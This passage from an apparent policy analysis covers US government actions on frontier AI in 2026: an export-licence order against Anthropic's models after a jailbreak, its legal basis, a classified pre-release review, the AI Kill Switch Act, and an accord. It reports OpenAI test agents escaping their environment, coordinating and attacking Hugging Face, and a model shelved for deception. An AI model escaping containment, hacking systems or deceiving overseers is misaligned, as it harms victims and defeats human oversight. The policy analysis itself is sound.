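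Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use them. The company could not reliably tell which of its customers were American, and the letter also covered its own foreign employees. R Street points out that people do not state their nationality when they open an account, and that nothing in the letter stopped an American from passing the models' answers to a foreigner. The licence would have been a poor barrier against spies if Anthropic had kept the service running for Americans.

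Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder, took over the negotiations from Amodei. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He released the more powerful model first, apparently because the government could choose who received it.

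On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models. He wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Customers began to regain access the next day.

| Evidence | The administration | Anthropic | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's findings | Received them from Amazon | Reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order | Not published |
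| Reason for the order | Knew it | Heard a verbal explanation | Has two conflicting accounts, from Sacks and from Anthropic |
| Letter of 12 June | Wrote it | Received it | Read it on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it |
| Organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 | Approved the list | Received the list | Not published |
| Technical changes that satisfied officials | Knew them | Made them | Not published |

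It is also unclear whether any government laboratory repeated Amazon's work before Lutnick signed the letter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the obvious place to do it, but that month the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to ask about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Outsiders could see from the British institute's results on Mythos Preview that the test networks had no defenders, but nobody outside the dispute can check the evidence against Fable 5 for a similar limitation.

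### The clauses that Lutnick cited

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, as the Commerce Department had done against Nvidia and AMD in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly, usually to restrict sales to particular customers who might be involved in weapons programmes, but calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

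Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that he cited:

- The interim-controls clause of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department put temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It can do so by telling a company that it needs a licence. The clause belongs to a part of the Act under which several agencies are supposed to identify such technologies together, with a period for public comment.
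- The military-intelligence rule, section 744.22 of the export regulations, requires a licence for exports that would serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela.

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers, and it is doubtful whether using a model counts as either. A customer's question goes to a data centre, where computers use the model's weights to calculate an answer. The weights stay there and only the answer is sent back, so customers receive nothing that would let them run the model themselves.

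If the customer is a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company typically "releases" technology by, for example, showing a Chinese engineer in California the blueprint of a controlled machine. It is much less clear whether Anthropic "releases" Fable 5 by letting the same engineer ask it a question.

### The case that the order was lawful

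The government's position is strongest on the model weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee access to them is much like showing that employee a blueprint. He thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis, unlike the Pentagon's supply chain designation. But a control on weights would apply only to people inside Anthropic, and it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

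The government could argue that the models' answers to ordinary customers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. Detailed instructions for such a tool might need a licence even though the models' weights were never transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter required a licence for the models and did not mention their answers. The government could reply that nobody can inspect millions of answers one at a time, so licensing the whole service was the only practical option. That reply works only if Fable's own filters were failing, which the two sides disputed.

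Another argument concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. If enough answers can produce a rough copy of the model, remote use can transfer the technology gradually. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation.

The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Computers run programs as object code, which people mostly cannot read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic only with foreigners already in the country, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

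Judges might also have deferred to the department. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review, and the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon considerable latitude in its case against Anthropic that September.

### The case that it exceeded the statute

The department's earlier rules are the main difficulty. In 2016 its export office, BIS, wrote that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. A customer of Fable 5 sees even less of the underlying technology than someone who rents a server.

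Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. The vote suggests that existing law does not cover such use, but legislators sometimes pass a bill simply to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The November rule on rented chips also suggests that remote use is not covered, because BIS required a licence to ship the chips but not to rent them.

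The military-intelligence rule fits the letter badly because it concerns the intelligence services of listed countries, whereas Lutnick's licence requirement would have applied to a nurse in Canada or a French engineer on Anthropic's staff. He did not say which intelligence use he had in mind. The best defence is that anyone can disguise their nationality online, so a Chinese or Russian agency could pose as a customer from any country, but by that reasoning the list of countries would have no effect on any online service. Anthropic could also have asked whether agencies had ever identified its models through the process that the interim-controls clause depends on.

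Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt software that has already been widely disseminated, since it said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. This argument seems weaker because nobody could download the model, and Anthropic would have had to claim both that it had published the model and that its customers never received it.

Other laws would have served the government no better. American sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Act requires a declared emergency and exempts informational materials, which might well include a model's answers. Officials had no statute written to stop a dangerous model, so they used the closest one.

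*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) describes Legion LegalTech as a maker of AI litigation software for lawyers. The company sued over the order on 23 June, arguing that remote access is not a release. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week later, and no court appears to have decided that question. The order was probably lawful as applied to the weights and the employees who handled them, but doubtful as applied to customers. Because the government withdrew the restrictions before the case was decided, it can send another company the same kind of letter.

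### When does a model become dangerous enough to stop?

Hoefer distinguishes two standards a government might apply. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether a model gives an adversary something it could not easily get elsewhere. Under a capability standard, they act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little risk because GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. This is consistent with its April warning about Mythos Preview, since the company claimed that the jailbreak had unlocked only commonplace abilities and that the safeguards still blocked the rest. But the warning may have hurt its case, because officials who had heard from the developer that such a model was too dangerous to release had good reason to take any weakness in its safeguards seriously.

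The case for a capability standard is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of new harm may act too late. But unless the standard also requires some minimum amount of added danger, nearly every frontier model would meet it. Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case was similar and had the same weakness. Hoefer also points out that a capability standard is easier to apply, because officials need to know only what one model can do, while an incremental judgement requires them to know what every other model can do as well. An agency short of technical staff will therefore tend towards the broader capability standard, whether or not it is the right one.

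### The review under Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June set up a review that does not depend on export law. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump had scrapped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies down against China, according to R Street. The version he signed works as follows:

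1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
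3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it gives access to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days cover only the time before the trusted partners receive the model. The order does not limit how long they may have it before its public release, so the total delay could be longer than 30 days.

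The NSA's tests should measure danger more directly than the computing threshold in Biden's order did. There are decent reasons for secrecy, since a company could train its model to do badly on a published test, and an attacker could learn from one. But secrecy means outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's threshold is sensible or whether the agency applies it evenly. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

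Bigo's account of security professionals also suggests a possible conflict of interest. The NSA understands offensive cyber tools because it uses them, which also gives it an interest in seeing new ones early. The Congressional Research Service notes that on 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency can assess a technology honestly while also being a customer for it, but outsiders cannot confirm that it has done so when the tests are classified.

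In Section 3(c), the administration denies that any of this is licensing. The section states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and does not stop the Commerce Department from requiring a licence under another law. Other clauses preserve agencies' existing powers and prevent anyone from enforcing the order in court. The letter to Anthropic therefore did not violate the executive order, even though it imposed the kind of requirement that the order had said the review would not impose.

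### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, OpenAI announced it would initially offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to selected partners. Altman said the government had asked for this and the administration had approved the partners. OpenAI complied but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit. The government published no order and cited no law.

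Two weeks after the Commerce letter, the administration also asked Anthropic's main rival to hold back a model, which is some evidence against the view that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. There was also evidence for that view. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth used the letter to celebrate having thrown Anthropic "out of our building—forever".

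Still, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order that carried penalties. Timing may partly explain this, because OpenAI had not yet released its model. If Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable 5, they began with a request in both cases and turned to the law only when Anthropic refused.

### A framework that nobody outside may read

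The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to write down how the voluntary review would work. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the document was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, that the tests and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but withheld. An Axios headline cited by Protect Democracy indicates that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and no government could recall.

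According to TechRadar, the White House argues that it has legitimate reasons to protect parts of the evaluation. That may well be true of the tests, but it is harder to see why a description of the procedure needs protection when the companies under review had already seen it.

Protect Democracy asked for the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The administration reached an agreement with the group later that month, but then declined to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, said that it had found 30 records with 60 pages in total and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises its index:

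- The framework itself is seven pages long and has the date 31 July.
- A draft of the executive order from 24 May includes discussion with government lawyers about legal authority. Officials cited this draft when Protect Democracy asked for the legal basis of the review.
- The other 28 records, from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before its release.

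The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, although it had been described in August as unclassified. Either officials classified it later or the August description was wrong, and the index does not show which.

The dates of the messages in the index show that officials were already clearing partners on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement and five weeks before the framework was final. They drew the names from customer lists that the companies had submitted in confidence. For at least those five weeks, the government was deciding who could use new models before it had finished the rules. The framework does not appear to have become public by early December, and no court ruling on the refusal has come to light.

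### Is it licensing in practice?

In its complaint, Protect Democracy calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The group argues that the executive now decides which companies may release advanced models, on what terms and to whom, without any apparent authority from Congress. R Street made a similar charge in June, describing the Anthropic letter as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

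For foreigners, the letter of 12 June was literally licensing, and it belongs at both step 3 and step 4 of the scale. Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Officials who believed the scheme was purely voluntary would probably have avoided the word "approve".

GPT-5.6 is a less certain case. No law prevented OpenAI from releasing it to everyone, so formally this was a voluntary agreement (step 1). But a law firm wrote on Mondaq that taking part in the review may prove close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That risk was particularly easy to imagine in late June, when OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best products off the market.

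Some evidence also supports the administration's side. The executive order has no penalties, and the Congressional Research Service treats a major developer's possible refusal as a gap in the scheme, which implies that companies have a choice. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release a new model. The government also dropped its one formal licence requirement within three weeks, which agencies would not usually do with a permanent licensing power.

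The claim is right about Anthropic in June and plausible about OpenAI two weeks later, but unproven for the months after August. We would know the scheme was voluntary if a company released a covered model without the review and suffered no consequences. We would know it was compulsory if a company that had declined to take part received an "is informed" letter. Neither seems to have happened in public. The 28 withheld messages might show whether officials ever refused a partner that a company had proposed.

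Anthropic accepted the power in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its statement on 12 June, the company repeated its support for a blocking power, provided that a statute made the process transparent and fair. The government had used such a power without that kind of statute, published findings or outside testing, none of which the export law required.

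## After the Hugging Face attack: alarm, bills and a voluntary accord, July to December 2026

Eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. This time outside researchers investigated and published their findings. Yet by early December the federal government had responded only with a voluntary accord, a task force and a consumer-protection inquiry. It does not appear to have used any binding power to restrict a developer because of the attack.

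### What happened in July

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running code. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July some of them got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

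Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute played down the incident in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), saying the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". He is partly right, because OpenAI had told the agents to look for weaknesses they could exploit. But it had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and it failed to contain its own test. The evidence was also much better than in June, when the government acted on an unpublished report about what a model might help people do. In July there was a real victim, and outsiders had examined the agents' behaviour.

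### Warnings and polls

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

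Staff at the leading laboratories were also worried. At The Curve, a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, one speculated that swarms of agents could take hospital systems offline, and another predicted that agents would gain control of weapons and refuse human commands. The Cato Institute reported these remarks without names, as the conference rules required. Both remarks are guesses that nobody can check, but the speakers work with the models.

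In late September, President Trump was still calling the reports of misbehaving agents a "HOAX" that his opponents were exploiting, according to Sanger (2026).

The public seems to have been more alarmed, but the polls are hard to interpret. A Cato Institute essay cites one in which 17 per cent of Americans thought advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this significantly or moderately likely. The essay does not name the pollster or give the sample size. "Moderately likely" could mean 10 per cent to one person and 50 per cent to another, so the answers cannot be compared with the researchers' numerical estimates of 2022 and 2023.

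*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll covered only people who had voted, not all adults. The finding also combines two issues, since someone might oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without fearing a loss of control of AI. The result does not show which new powers the public would accept.

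### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describe how it would work:

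1. The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
2. The company must keep the technical ability to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power, disable a single function or shut the whole system down.
3. It must report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days.
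4. The secretary of homeland security may then issue an emergency order, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the danger.
5. The company carries out the order itself, preserves the model's weights and records, and confirms that it has complied. Officials can check this through audits and inspections.

An incident qualifies if unintended behaviour by an AI system causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It can also qualify before anyone is hurt, for example if the system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Another trigger is pursuing a goal the developer never intended. That could describe ordinary software faults, and much would therefore depend on how officials applied the rule of proportionality.

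A company could take its objections to the homeland security secretary, who had issued the order. Federal courts can normally review such orders too, but they might take weeks to act, and a shutdown could do most of its commercial damage in the first few days.

The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to systems offered to outside customers, whereas OpenAI had not released the model involved. The first exclusion makes sense because testers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, but Congress could limit it to tests that stay inside the test environment. The bill might not have covered the jailbreak that led to the June order either, because that jailbreak concerned what people could get a model to do.

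Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the $500 million revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day, far less than the larger fine. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could in theory pay the fine and keep operating.

Thierer doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop an attack. This objection is stronger against the department's orders than against the duty to build a working shutdown mechanism, which would help a company act before any official contacted it. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. That objection applies to nearly every safety rule, and it matters only if companies would otherwise have done more.

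In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

### Does existing law suffice?

In September Trump said the government could already rein in AI threats through the Defense Production Act and other national security laws. Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws against frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

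The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies supply something than to making them stop doing something. Officials can use Title VII to demand information, as Biden did. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, so he could try to redirect the computing power that a dangerous system uses. But he would need to show that this promoted the national defence, and might also have to find that computing power was scarce and essential to that defence.

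The other laws also have gaps. Export controls and emergency economic powers depend on a foreign person, place or threat, but in July one American company's agents attacked another American company. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the executive order of 2 June directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But hacking offences generally require intent, which would be hard to prove against a company that lost control of a test. Trump's claim is therefore doubtful for a domestic accident, although existing law gives him considerable power when foreigners are involved.

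A stopgap spending bill kept the Defense Production Act from lapsing in the autumn of 2026. Section 2004 extended the Act's powers until the bill itself expired on 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), and Trump signed it on 2 September.

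By early December Congress had not extended the Act, which Trump had named as protection against AI, beyond 11 December. The White House wanted another stopgap, which could run until 31 March (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). The extension therefore depended on a dispute unrelated to AI, since negotiators were divided mainly over money for the war in Iran (IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*).

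If the Act lapsed, the powers to compel supply and to demand information would end, but some provisions, including those on voluntary agreements with industry and on reviewing foreign investment, have no expiry date. Congress could also renew the Act on different terms. The Congressional Research Service says that the House bill to modernise it would extend it to 2031. The bill would also confine Title I to declared emergencies, so a president would have to publicly declare an emergency before using Title I against an AI company.

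### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX AI) had lunch with Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the safeguards in the one-page document:

- controls during training and use, to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from entering computer systems without permission;
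- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, to which the internal team and the auditor report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government cannot enforce it, so it is step 1 on the scale. The document says only that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time".

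Biden had obtained similar promises in July 2023. Sanger reports one advance, a commitment to place outside experts inside the companies and give them the power to raise the alarm. Amodei's essay had called for this, but the law firm's list includes only an auditor, who might visit once a year. The companies could satisfy the law firm's version without letting any outsider watch a model in training.

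David Sacks, Trump's former adviser, argued that the accord was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". He is probably right that diplomacy is slow, but Congress could have passed a domestic law without waiting for another country. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 promises, said his colleagues had recognised that promises alone would not be enough, so Biden had followed the promises with an order. The summer's incidents support his view, because companies that had made safety promises still lost control of their agents.

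Companies can sometimes keep voluntary promises even if it means giving up a product. OpenAI had just shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it showed high levels of what the company called deception. This was a serious commercial sacrifice, but outsiders had only OpenAI's account of it, and nothing required other companies to do the same.

The accord is also legally vulnerable because its signatories, who compete with each other, promise to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that such cooperation may break antitrust law, and plaintiffs had already sued over an alleged joint plan to slow AI development. The voluntary-agreement section of the Defense Production Act can protect companies from such claims, but only if the government follows a formal procedure, and there is no sign that it did so for the accord.

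### The Super Intelligence Force and the trade commission

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Michael wrote the threat assessment against Anthropic in March.

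Bigo would notice that two of the group's four leaders come from security agencies. But its first task was ordinary legal work. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the group met in late October to consider how existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for harm.

Ferguson's commission was also investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expected it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Such demands are a reporting duty, step 2 on the scale, under ordinary consumer law. Baker Botts places the start of the inquiry after the summer's attacks, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, the attack did not prompt the inquiry, though it may have raised its stakes.

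Ferguson has also warned that companies may use safety fears to obtain regulations that form a "moat" against smaller competitors. Critics made a similar charge against the extinction warning of 2023, but Ferguson is an official in a deregulating government.

### State laws on reports and audits

States imposed more binding duties than Washington did. A 2025 California law already required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California passed laws to check AI auditors' qualifications. These are mostly step 2 measures, because a company may continue its work once it has reported.

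Warnings influenced at least one governor, JB Pritzker of Illinois, whom the Cato Institute quotes as saying that politicians should listen "when experts and industry leaders sound the alarm bell". The states' response still looks like ordinary politics, since legislatures passed these laws without declaring an emergency.

Meanwhile the federal government was trying to limit state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that created a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this. Colorado had replaced its AI law with a weaker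 one in May, while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress was divided over the same question. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would keep stricter state laws, but its Republican sponsor had not agreed to it. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a trade association told the panel that differing state rules could be especially costly for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to suspending state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". One national standard would make sense for a danger that crosses state borders, but blocking state laws before Congress has agreed on that standard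 would leave a gap in regulation.

### Should states limit emergency powers in advance?

Governors can already do a good deal in an emergency. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares one may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. The Cato Institute fears that alarm about AI will make officials too willing to use these powers, and wants legislatures to set limits before a crisis:

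- **Trigger.** A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own warning would not be enough.
- **Review.** A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it.
- **Duration.** It would expire on a fixed date, and every renewal would need new evidence and another vote.
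- **Scope.** The law would list the powers available for an AI incident and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking property or suspending unrelated laws.

The trigger for emergency powers is the hardest part to get right. Cato says the limits it proposes would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis, but an independent finding can take much longer. OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the attackers, and METR published its findings more than six weeks after the attack. A legislature could solve this by letting the governor act alone for a few days and requiring an independent finding before it approves an extension.

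Bjørnskov and Voigt's pandemic study suggests that the scope of emergency powers may matter more than what triggers them, but it covered national constitutions, so the result may not hold for American governors.

There is also a case for creating a specific power now, because officials had to improvise with export law in June. A law written calmly could specify who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Higgs's account of dormant powers is the main argument against creating such a power, because a future official could revive it for another purpose.

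A narrow power with Cato's limits built in seems safer than a broad one or improvisation. It would probably have to be federal, because a governor can close a data centre but the company may be able to run the same model in another state.

### Why the response was weaker than in June

Ideology alone cannot explain why one alarm led to an order and the next to a voluntary accord. It does explain the administration's usual preference for light regulation, and Trump's "HOAX" remark shows how little he accepted the new warnings. But Trump was also president, with the same preference, in June, when his commerce secretary took two models off the market.

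Industry access is a more plausible explanation. The executives had lunch with the president on the day they agreed to regulate themselves. Altman had met Senator Ted Cruz eight days after OpenAI's disclosure (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic had fewer friends in the administration in June, but by September it was at the same lunch and received the same light treatment. Its chief executive had also asked for a slower pace and closer outside checks, so the accord was not simply what the companies wanted.

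Businesses use alarm to seek measures that protect them. In November, 35 business associations cited AI-enabled attacks when they asked Congress to renew for ten years a law on sharing information about cyber threats (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The law makes sharing voluntary and shields companies from liability.

The NBC poll suggests that the elections should have pushed politicians towards stronger measures. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but would not take control until January. Meanwhile, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special AI committee because they wanted to protect their own jurisdiction. The wait for the new Congress explains only some of the delay, because the old Congress still passed a law to speed up the building of data centres and other projects. Trump signed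 it on 3 December and presented it as a way to compete with China (Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

Rivalry with China fits more of the evidence. The June order restricted foreigners, and the November rule on rented chips and the chip bills intended for the defence package were both aimed mainly at China. The Hugging Face attack had no foreign culprit, and regulating the company responsible would have burdened an American competitor in the race with China. The administration argued that regulation would help China get ahead.

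The two dangers also differed in ways that had little to do with politics. Fable 5 was on sale, so an order could remove it from users at once, and according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused to withdraw it voluntarily. The model in the July attack was still inside OpenAI, which acknowledged the attack and worked with the victim to investigate. Requiring an export licence would not have stopped agents from escaping a test at an American company. Preventing another escape required rules on how companies test their models, and Congress had not written any.

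The attack also killed nobody. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after the break-in, which had no noticeable effect on most Americans.
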